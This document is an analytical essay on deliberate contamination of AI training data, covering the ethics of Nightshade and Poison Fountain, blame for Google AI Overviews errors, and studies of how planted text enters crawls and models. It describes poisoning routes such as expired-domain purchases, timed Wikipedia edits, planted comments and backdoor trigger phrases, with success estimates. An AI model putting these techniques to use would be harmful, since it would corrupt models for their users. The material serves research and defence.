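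Nightshade does need a defence, because it is designed to spoil a model for all its users. Its inventors offer it as a deterrent to developers who ignore requests not to collect an artist's work. The defence therefore depends first on whether those developers wrong the artist. Many artists think they do. In the survey for *Glaze*, participants were often less troubled by the existence of AI art than by the use of their work without permission or payment. A developer might reply that the model learns from an artist's pictures much as a student learns in a gallery. If that is right, the artist faces a new competitor, and a competitor's skill does not justify damaging its tools. Her case is stronger if she explicitly refused permission and the developer used her work anyway.

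She can also reasonably argue that contamination is necessary. Shan and colleagues point out that compliance with opt-out lists and robots.txt is voluntary, and that an artist can't reliably tell whether a developer has complied. Lawsuits take years. She could stop posting her work, but over 95% of the surveyed artists show their art online, and many find customers that way. Among those who post, 53% expected to post less or already did, and 55% of that group thought posting less would seriously hurt their careers. It seems too much to ask her to give up her livelihood so that a developer can ignore her refusal.

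The removal research is a bigger problem for her than it was for Glaze, because a harmful measure that doesn't avert a threat cannot be necessary to avert it. Daniel Statman, in "On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense" (2008), argues that victims who fight back without hope of success may be defending their honour. An illustrator might say the same of refusing to be copied quietly. But honour is a weak reason for harming users who have never copied anything from her.

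The harm to each user is usually small. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat has wasted a minute and can try another program. The developer can go back to an earlier version of the model, at some expense. If the developer has overridden the artist's refusal, that much harm to users seems proportionate. It would be harder to accept if many artists together made a model useless, as in the test with 250 subjects, since some users depend on these tools for their own income. The case for Nightshade is therefore strongest when an artist has refused permission and uses it only on her own pictures, so that a developer who respects her wishes never encounters it.

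### Is sabotage civil disobedience?

Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University defend a broader use of poisoning in *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?*, published in The Conversation in April 2026. They place it in a long history of resistance that includes Rosa Parks's defiance of segregation on an Alabama bus, farm workers who broke machinery and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. They add that ordinary people have the means, citing the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model of any size.

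Tanner and her co-authors mainly argue that people may be justified in breaking the law when practices it permits cause serious injustice. AI companies operate with the state's approval, and they may be undermining privacy, copyright, secure work and children's safety. If so, poisoning their data could be ethical even if it is illegal, especially when the aim is to prevent mass unemployment or protect elections. A significant problem, they acknowledge, is that people trust AI systems too much. Users may therefore believe a poisoned model's answers, and the protest may then add to the harms it opposes.

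The article quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". His own account, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is rather demanding. He defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The people who commit it appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and they show their general respect for the law by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. Rawls thinks it is justified mainly against clear and serious injustice, once ordinary political appeals have failed.

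Parks fits this description well. She refused in front of other passengers, the police arrested her, and everyone could see what she objected to. Data poisoning is usually closer to the salt in the sugar bowl, which fits the description badly because the culprit hides and a hotel guest gets the bad coffee.

Poison Fountain fairly clearly meets one of Rawls's four conditions, non-violence. Publishing bad code is non-violent in the ordinary sense because it injures nobody directly, although the talk of weapons is not reassuring. The project also appears to be conscientious, since its website gives a moral reason and nobody has reported that the members make money from it. But their anonymity makes their sincerity hard to check, because a rival company or a hostile government could publish the same statement and supply the same code.

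The project announces its purpose publicly, but its members conceal their names and website owners conceal the links. By staying anonymous, the members also decline to accept the legal consequences, if there are any. A deeper difference from Rawls is that they do not seem to be appealing to the majority at all, since someone who says that only weapons are left has given up on persuading the public to change the law.

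Other philosophers find Rawls too strict about openness. Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), holds that people engaged in civil disobedience can act secretly and explain themselves afterwards, because advance notice may allow the authorities to stop them. Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), goes further, arguing that serious injustice can justify "uncivil" disobedience, which may be covert, evasive or anonymous throughout. Rawls himself used the term "conscientious evasion" for secret violations of the laws that required Americans to return escaped slaves, and he did not treat secrecy as proof of bad faith.

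On these accounts, Poison Fountain's secrecy doesn't settle whether it is legitimate, but its defenders still have to show that the sabotage does some good. Hiding an escaped slave helped that person directly, whereas a page of faulty code helps only if it enters a training collection, makes a model worse and thereby reduces some injustice or danger. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a post on a Polish digital humanities blog, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems successfully but finds it hard to regard this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content. That seems right about most poisoning, since making a chatbot write worse code gives neither payment nor control to an artist whose pictures a developer has already used.

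### An illustrator and an anonymous group

The difference between the two arguments is clearer when each contaminator is judged by the test meant for the other. Suppose an illustrator has refused permission for training, treats her own pictures with Nightshade and says so on her website. She is acting publicly and without violence, and because her name is on the site, she could not easily escape the legal consequences if a court ruled against her. Rawls would ask whether she is defending a principle or only her income, since he does not think self-interest alone can justify civil disobedience. She can answer that every artist should have the same right to refuse. She may well meet all four conditions, but she may not need to. Whether altering her own pictures breaks the law depends on the limits of legal self-help. If it does not, her conduct is closer to a boycott than to civil disobedience.

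An anonymous group that publishes faulty code, as Poison Fountain does, would find it harder to meet the conditions of self-defence. Its members would say that they are defending humanity. Even a great deal of broken software would be proportionate if it helped prevent a catastrophe, but it is hard to see how it would. A person who fears powerful AI has little reason to prefer powerful AI that makes more mistakes. Eric Hal Schwartz, in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026), argues that the large AI companies filter their data heavily, while systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower collections with fewer checks. The sabotage might therefore do most damage to systems that nobody considers a threat to humanity.

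The group also has not shown that poisoning is necessary. If its members do work at AI companies, they could resign, speak publicly or give evidence to regulators, all of which harm fewer people. The project dismisses regulation as insufficient because AI is already widely available, but that objection applies at least as strongly to poisoning, which cannot affect a model that has finished training.

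The harm is also likely to fall on people who have not threatened anybody, such as a programmer who accepts a model's faulty suggestion or a customer whose bank runs the resulting program. One variant, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, is more selective about which developers it affects. This unaffiliated add-on for forum software lists its poisoned pages in robots.txt by default, so only a developer whose crawler ignored that file would collect them. This comes closer to defending a boundary, although much of the harm would still fall on that developer's users.

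The illustrator could reduce the harm further by labelling every picture as treated. A developer who saw the label and left her work out would be doing what she asked. The group cannot label its code, because developers would then discard it and the sabotage would fail.

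## The view that those who collect the data and deploy the model are responsible

Many critics of AI companies blame the companies for whatever their systems repeat, because a contaminator can only publish a page, while the developer decides whether a model learns from it and the deployer decides whether the public sees the result. Developers choose to train on unchecked text although they know the web is full of jokes and lies. Developers and deployers also earn money from the models and can do more than anyone else to keep those jokes and lies away from users.

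The argument applies even when nobody was trying to influence a machine, as in its best-known example.

### Glue on pizza and a rock a day

In mid-May 2024, Google began showing all its users in the United States AI Overviews, which are machine-written summaries above the ordinary search results. People soon shared strange examples. According to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, some users who asked how to make cheese stick to pizza read that they could use "non-toxic glue", and others read that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. Google replied that these were isolated examples from very uncommon searches.

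404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* reported that the glue suggestion came from a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. The advice to eat rocks came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, but the overview cited a copy, ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021). ResFrac, a geological software company, had reposted the article because the photograph showed one of its advisers. In May 2024 it added a line to the page welcoming "our AI visitors".

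None of these people meant to fool a machine, so this was not deliberate contamination. If authors were always responsible, a Reddit user would be at fault for failing to foresee, more than a decade in advance, that a search engine would present his joke as cooking advice.

In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, Google explains that the feature summarises pages found by the search system, as well as drawing on what a model learned in training, so these were failures of retrieval. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and few pages discuss the question seriously, which Google calls a "data void". The overview had linked to one of the few sites that dealt with the subject. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking in pregnancy.

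This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't excuse much. A person who found only one page in favour of eating rocks would suspect a joke. Someone trying to contaminate the data would also look for a data void, because a new page there has little competition. ProPublica mentions a BBC reporter who published a made-up article naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated the claim. The trouble with Reddit was also predictable. According to 404 Media, when Google announced that it would pay for Reddit's data, people joked that the forum's posts would poison Google's AI.

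Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited satire, limited user-generated content such as forum posts where it could mislead, and became more selective about which searches produce an overview. But a developer found that a search for how much glue to add to pizza still produced the advice, and 9to5Google reported that it now came from news articles about the original mistake. The journalists had written nothing false, so this time the fault was plainly in Google's system.

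Errors about health have been more serious. In January 2026, according to TechSpot, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called the opposite of the right advice, and had given incorrect information about liver tests. Google removed some of these overviews, but Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that it did so only for particular phrases. In 2024, Google had said that it does not simply fix searches one by one.

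Google's AI overviews now rely less on forums and social media than its ordinary search results do. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran popular searches for forty days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. Forums and social media supplied 14.2% of the links in the overviews and 49.9% of those on the first page of results. In overviews on health, they supplied 10.7% of the links.

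The team also divided the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The true figure could be as low as 5%, because the team did not check social media pages. But this test measures whether an overview agrees with its sources, not whether it is true, so the advice about rocks would have passed.

### Control and benefit

Sadeddine and colleagues argue that because nobody can force everyone who writes on the web to avoid bias, the power to limit the effects of poor data lies with the companies that offer the models. Citing earlier work, they add that developers often choose web text for its convenience and accessibility rather than its quality.

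The power to prevent a harm does not by itself make someone responsible for it, but *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, gives a reason to connect the two. It argues that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that gives that person a reason to take care. For jokes, this is clearly the company, because the alternative is for millions of people to stop joking online or to label every joke in case a machine copies it.

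A planted lie is different, because the liar could have avoided the harm just by keeping quiet. Calabresi's test therefore seems to favour the attack view here. But the liar may be impossible to find, and threatening someone who can't be found prevents very little. The company may then be the easiest party to hold responsible, even though the liar could more easily have avoided the harm.

The argument from benefit is that a company should not keep the gains from a risky activity while other people bear the losses. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to its posts. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, quoted in Boing Boing (2024), points out that Reddit's users and moderators get nothing. Other publishers may lose from Google's AI overviews. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages in overviews carry advertising, and they cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced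 clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. It would be strange to hold a writer who lost readers to an overview responsible for its mistakes as well.

Benefit is a weaker ground for blame than control. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in Google gains from AI Overviews but has done nothing wrong. Still, benefit helps to decide who should pay for precautions or compensate someone who is hurt. AI companies sometimes try to pass this responsibility on. Their terms of service commonly make users responsible for a model's output. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that if a model kept defaming a politician, the people who had asked about her would then be liable, a result they call absurd.

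On this view, writers take on no duty when a machine copies their work. A joke relies on what its readers know, and The Onion's readers know that it is satire. 404 Media calls the glue episode an indictment of Google's AI, "not of Reddit or of the internet's shitposters". Since 2024, anyone who jokes on Reddit can foresee that a chatbot may repeat the joke, but that does not seem enough to create a duty to write literally, because such a duty would greatly impoverish human conversation and a company could prevent the harm in other ways.

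But a writer who publishes a lie so that a chatbot will repeat it is writing for the chatbot's users and owes them the same honesty as any other readers. The argument therefore fully excuses the Reddit joker but hardly excuses the peptide sellers.

### Liars, small developers and the cost of vetting

People who hold the attack view reply that a company's carelessness does not excuse a deceiver, any more than it would excuse the man with the false road sign. That is right, but the deceiver's blame does not excuse the company.

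Google blames those who manipulate its systems, but also accepts the job of catching them. According to Search Engine Land, Google used to define spam as deceiving users or manipulating its systems into ranking content highly. Google's current policy adds attempts to manipulate the generative AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it added no new rules, but clarified that the existing ones cover AI answers. In October, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reported that Google had also added a category of spam in user-generated content.

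A second reply is that developers much smaller than Google, such as university groups, cannot read all their training data. If each of the 9.7 billion web documents left in Olmo 3's data after deduplication took a minute to read, about 80,000 people would have to read full-time for a year. This would be impractical even for Google. Developers who release their models openly also lose control over how they are used, because anyone can download a copy and use it for a purpose the developer never intended.

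Developers cannot have a duty to read all their training data, but they still have more modest duties. A small developer can publish what it trained on, say what it did not check and warn against medical use. It can also use automatic filters, which cost far less than human readers but may not work well against planted text. If a hospital builds a chatbot on the model despite the warning, the hospital takes on a risk that the developer declined. Otherwise, a rich deployer could avoid responsibility by choosing a model from a poor developer.

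The third reply is that strict vetting would make models worse. If developers kept only text from publishers they trusted, they would lose much of what people know from experience, such as how a drug's side effects feel or how to repair a discontinued boiler. The loss would be greatest for languages with few edited publications. In the 2024 post in which it limited the use of forums, Google also said they are often a great source of first-hand information.

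Google has since moved back towards using forum and social media posts. In May, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google's AI answers would include previews of these posts, with the name of the writer or community. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* reports that information from Reddit had caused at least one of the early errors. In one example from Google, the previews appeared under the heading "Expert Advice", and MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* criticises Google for not making clear how it decides who is an expert.

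Showing the name still seems a reasonable compromise. Someone who reads that a member of a photography forum recommends a certain exposure time can decide how much to trust the advice. But showing the name works only for retrieved text, not for advice that a model learned in training.

### A false medical claim and the five parties who pass it on

According to ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), Swedish researchers invented a disease, put symptoms, scientific papers and a history for it online, and found that leading chatbots gave health advice about it. The researchers did this as a test, but a seller might do the same for money.

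Suppose a man sells tea made from a plant called merrowleaf. He joins a forum for people with high blood pressure and poses as several patients who say the tea allowed them to stop taking their tablets. A non-profit web archive copies the threads, and a developer trains a model on the archive. A pharmacy chain licenses the model for a health chatbot and adds a search tool that links each answer to a related page. A woman asks the chatbot whether she can give up her tablets. It replies that some patients manage with merrowleaf tea and links to one of the threads. She stops taking her tablets and has a stroke.

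Each party's responsibility depends on how much it contributed to the stroke, what it could have foreseen, what it could have done to prevent the stroke, and what it gained. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used similar criteria, including power and privilege, in "Responsibility and Global Justice" (2006), an essay about sweatshops. She separated blame for a past harm from the duty to change the process that produced it, and in this case the two fall on different people.

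All four criteria count against the author. Without his posts, the chatbot would not have mentioned the tea. He may never have thought about chatbots, but he wanted patients to believe him and could foresee that one of them would stop taking her tablets. He could have prevented all of this by not posting, and he made money from the tea. However, the author can no longer undo the damage once the developer has trained the model.

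The forum contributed less, since he could have posted elsewhere. Its moderators probably know that sellers pose as patients, but volunteers cannot investigate every member. A forum is more responsible if it belongs to a company that sells its posts to developers, because the company gains from the text and can control who copies it. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that Reddit had blocked other search engines' crawlers while Google paid for access. A forum that sells patients' stories as training data ought to make some effort to check that patients wrote them.

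The archive is the least responsible. It copied the threads along with about two billion other pages, for researchers and many other users, and earned nothing from the developer. If the archive had not existed, the developer could have sent out its own crawler.

The developer turned the posts into something a model would repeat, and it earns licence fees from the model. It had no reason to know about merrowleaf, but it knew that health forums contain false claims. It could have given less weight to medical advice from forums, tested the model with questions about stopping medication, or trained it to refer such questions to a doctor. The developer is to blame if it took none of these precautions, and much less so if it took them and this claim still got through.

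The pharmacy chain was closest to the patient. It knew that people would ask about their medicines and that they tend to trust a pharmacy. It could have limited the chatbot to approved medical texts, or prevented it from advising anyone to stop a prescribed drug. A careful reader who followed the link would have seen that the evidence was a forum thread, but many people do not follow links. A pharmacy should not expect its customers to check its medical advice.

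The author therefore deserves most of the blame, followed by the pharmacy chain and then the developer. The two companies are mainly responsible for preventing another stroke, because they can still change what the chatbot tells people. They would have that duty even if neither had been careless.

The table shows how blame changes if one fact in the story is different.

| Party | As described | The author was joking | The developer had been warned | The deployer gave no sources |
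|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Most of the blame | None if forum members could see the joke; some if a worried patient might not | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Forum | A little; more if it sells its posts | Almost none | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Archive | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none, unless it received the warning too | Almost none |
| Developer | Some, if its general precautions were poor | The same fault, with no liar to share the blame | Much more, if it did nothing | Unchanged |
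| Deployer | A good deal | The same fault, with no liar to share the blame | More, if the developer passed on the warning | More, because the patient could not see where the claim came from |

The companies' conduct is no worse if the author was joking than if the author was lying, since they trained on the same unchecked text and offered the same advice. They look more responsible when the author was joking only because nobody else did anything wrong. So although the glue episode makes a good case against Google, it is a poor guide to cases where the author lied.

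A warning makes the largest difference to the developer, which already faced a general risk of false claims but now knows about a particular one that could kill somebody. Retraining might be too slow or expensive, but the developer could tell its deployers at once and help them block answers about merrowleaf. If it does nothing, it resembles the author in one important respect, because it knowingly leaves patients at risk of believing something false.

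If the model gives no sources, the patient cannot easily check the answer and has to trust the model, a problem Sadeddine and colleagues call a "source barrier". A clear warning to ask a pharmacist would help a little, but companies do not always make such warnings prominent. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accuses Google of playing down the warning that its medical advice may be wrong.

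All of this assumes that somebody connects the stroke with the chatbot. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that usually nobody could, because no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting the harm. The developer might then never receive a warning and could truthfully say that it had not known about merrowleaf, but it would be partly responsible for its ignorance if it had given patients no way to report harm.

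## Does planted text reach training data?

Researchers studying data poisoning long assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and examined only the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points to a vast literature of this kind and examines whether an outsider could get anything into the data at all.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

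Carlini and colleagues found two ways to plant material in training data. One uses the collections of captioned pictures on which image models are trained. Many of these collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and sharing them legally risky, so each developer has to download the pictures. When a site on the list closes and its domain name expires, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures. Earlier poisoning experiments had succeeded with shares that small. The team also bought some expired domains and logged the requests they received, without serving any pictures. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned.

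Planted text could also reach training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a false edit captured in a copy stays there even after volunteers revert it. Wikipedia made these copies on a published schedule and in a predictable order, so an editor could have guessed roughly when a given article would be copied. The team estimated that 6.5% of English articles were vulnerable to edits timed this way, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages it checked. The team made no edits itself, and it expected blocks on suspicious accounts to keep any real campaign far below these figures.

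To check whether anyone had already done this, the team searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only confirmed match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Six of the collections now publish a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the most popular download program can check it. But three collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Even where hashes exist, a developer who checks them may have to discard more than half of the pictures that are still online. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the others.

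Expired domains are also less of a danger to chatbots than to image models, because Common Crawl stores the text of a page when it visits. A new owner of the domain can influence later crawls but can't change what is already in the archive. Wikipedia is still a possible route, and a contaminator doesn't need to time an edit if nobody notices the false claim. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia pages often cited the network's sites. Still, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train the Olmo 3 models. Most of the rest comes from the open web.

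### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for that larger part. Suppose Tolvane praises its secateurs in the comments under articles on other people's websites. For a comment to end up in training data, the page has to accept it, the extraction program has to keep it and the filters have to pass the page. The inclusion probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each calculated only for pages that passed the previous step.

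The team took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, it worked only on the saved copies, replacing the existing comments with its own short questions and answers. It then ran the pages through Resiliparse, the extractor used for Olmo 3, and the planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. Dolma 3's filters then passed 28.8% of the pages on simple rules such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those as English, and 47.1% of the English pages on quality. Multiplying the three filter rates gives an overall pass rate of 5.5%.

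The table follows 100,000 pages picked at random from the archive, on the assumption that somebody tries to leave a comment on every one.

| Step | Chance of passing | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | about 2,445 |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | about 704 |
| The page passes as English | 40.4% | about 284 |
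| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 134 |

So the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its own measurements multiply to the lower figure.)

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. To reach 0.13%, a contaminator would have to comment on every page that has a comment system, or about 75 million pages in an archive of 2.2 billion. This makes 0.13% an upper limit for contamination through comments, and no single campaign is likely to come near it. A 37-word comment is also much shorter than an encyclopedia article. However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Since the filters discard most pages, the commented pages would make up more than 0.13% of what remains.

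For Tolvane, the more useful number is the chance that a comment reaches the final collection once it is on a page, which is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. By the paper's calculation, a contaminator who wants 250 planted documents in the collection, the number that installed a backdoor in earlier experiments, would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. But most of those pages have no comment system, which anyone can see before trying. At 4%, about 6,000 comments that stay up would be enough, and spammers already post far more than that.

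The 3.4% counts every page with a comment system, even those that don't let strangers post. In the team's larger count of such pages, only 23% let people post without an account. If Tolvane posted only on those pages, and they were otherwise like the rest, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. Many sites also have spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page, and site owners delete comments. The estimate also starts from pages the crawler had already collected, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears.

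The inclusion probability would be higher for a multilingual model, because its developer would not use the English filter, which removes about 60% of the pages that reach it. If the remaining filters treated other languages the same as English, the probability would be about 0.3%. Graf and colleagues also expect planted text to make up a larger share of the data in languages with little text online.

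The comment itself seems to have little effect on whether a page passes the filters. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, and the team found no significant difference between the two rates. The team also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. This is what one would expect if the filters judge the whole page. Tolvane's comment would then get in if the article above it is good, and Tolvane could do little to improve its chances.

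Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. In the team's test, claims that one brand was better than another survived this rewriting in 65.3% of documents. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2%, and the trigger phrase of a backdoor meant to produce unsafe answers survived in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore seems to work fairly well against the odder kinds of poison but poorly against propaganda and marketing, which are written in ordinary sentences.

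### Why advertisements don't get in

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements on respectable sites fails almost completely as a way to plant text in training data. Where an automated advertisement will appear, the page contains only an empty slot and a script. When a person opens the page, the script runs an auction among advertisers, and the winner's advertisement fills the slot. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saves the slot empty. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive.

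Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most ad slots now filled, but three quarters held a frame, which is a separate embedded page whose contents the browser keeps apart from the surrounding text. Only 5.6% put text directly into the page, and none of that text came from an advertiser. About two thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google shows when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray code. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which publishers place on their own sites as ordinary text.

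The comparison with advertisements makes the comment estimate more believable because it shows that the same method can produce a negative result. But the estimate relies on simulated placement and one open set of filters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may crawl different pages and filter them differently, perhaps more strictly, and outsiders can't check.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab's April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, traced a real campaign by counting archived pages from the Pravda network's English-language site. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably begun to rank the site as more valuable. The site itself grew much faster than its archived portion, so Common Crawl was still taking only a sample.

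Planted text has therefore reached the archive that many developers start from, though it is a tiny part of that archive. Even if all 40,000 pages had been in a single monthly crawl of 2.2 billion, they would have made up about one page in 55,000. The count is not enough to support DFRLab's claim that such a concentration "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. DFRLab counted archived pages, which it says developers filter before training, and the effect of those pages also depends on how much text it takes to change a model's responses.

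DFRLab used a text-completion test to find out whether a model had learned such material. It gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. If a model produces several paragraphs of an article word for word, they were almost certainly in its training data. The test works best on a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, because post-training hides much of what a chatbot has memorised. DFRLab chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of the few large base models that are public.

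The audit could not test Pravda's own articles in this way because the model's training data stops in December 2023 and most of the network's content is newer. It found Pravda content in the archive and other propaganda in the model. Press reports that combine these findings make a claim that nobody has shown to be true.

The other propaganda gave mixed results. Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The article repeated the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. This shows that state propaganda can pass a large developer's filters, but it doesn't show that planting works, because RT has many human readers and nothing suggests that it wrote the article for machines.

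Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, is closer to a real test. One of its sites, Reliable Russian News, had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl by the end of 2023, yet DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of its content. DFRLab takes this as evidence that archived pages are not necessarily used in training. Meta's filters may well have removed the site. But models tend to memorise passages that are repeated many times in their training data, so Llama could also have trained on each of these pages once or twice and be unable to reproduce them. Prompting a model to reproduce a text can therefore give strong evidence that the text was in its training data, but only weak evidence that it wasn't.

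Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Many of its pages are in the archive, but those that DFRLab checked were empty because the sites load their articles with scripts. The same sites also carry paid press releases as plain text, and Llama could reproduce some of those, including one from China's state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War. However, press releases appear on many sites at once, so these may have entered Llama's training data from somewhere else.

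### Chinese state media and copying

The best evidence that a government's text reaches training data in large amounts comes from a case where nobody has shown that the government intended to influence AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had either scripted for newspapers or chosen for an official study app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that also appeared in those articles.

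More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team tested the developers' models with a shorter version of the completion test. The team picked twenty-word phrases typical of the state's articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. In the team's later tests, newer models completed the state's phrases considerably more often.

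Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and unintended. China's government was already scripting newspapers for its own citizens long before chatbots existed, so most of this text falls outside the definition of deliberate contamination. But only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest presumably came from people and websites that had copied or quoted the articles. If deliberately planted text is copied in the same way, it can reach training data even when crawlers miss the original site, and a developer who blocks that site will miss most of the copies.

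### What tests of chatbots can show

The best-known figure about the Pravda network comes from a test of chatbots' answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in the Harvard Misinformation Review, put the rate for four chatbots at 5%.

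Larger tests followed in 2026. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned outlet founded by the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe by far the largest test in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in December. They built a system that automatically writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine.

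| Test | What it asked | Chatbots or models | Answers | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 10 | 450 | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions | 4 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 5 | 3,000 | About one in six |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 generated questions | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% on propaganda themes, lower on ordinary questions |

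Much of the gap between the earliest two results comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked chatbots, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" He had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the supposed ban. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were worded as if the false claim were true, and another third were designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. NewsGuard's 33% figure combines answers to these prompts with answers to innocent questions, and includes answers that repeated a claim with only a warning to be careful.

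The second test also took place later, on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, and five of the test's thirteen questions came from that report. By then the chatbots could find articles debunking those claims, and developers had had time to react. The 5% figure may therefore be too low for March, though 33% is surely too high for ordinary use.

The choice of questions explains the high early figure better than the small scale of the tests does. A small sample can make a rate too low as well as too high, and in Greene and Shapiro's own results the rate fell when the questions did not come from propaganda. In their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they say earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale, though they also criticise the opaque way earlier tests constructed questions. Question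 choice could also explain Demos's higher figure, because its questions concerned the claims of a single outlet.

### Grooming or gaps in coverage

In a study by Alyukov and colleagues, only 34 of 416 chatbot answers cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support a false claim. All 34 came from NewsGuard's questions or from questions about details that only Pravda had reported, such as thirteen Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. None came from questions about well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they encounter a data void, like the one that Google blamed for the advice to eat rocks. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

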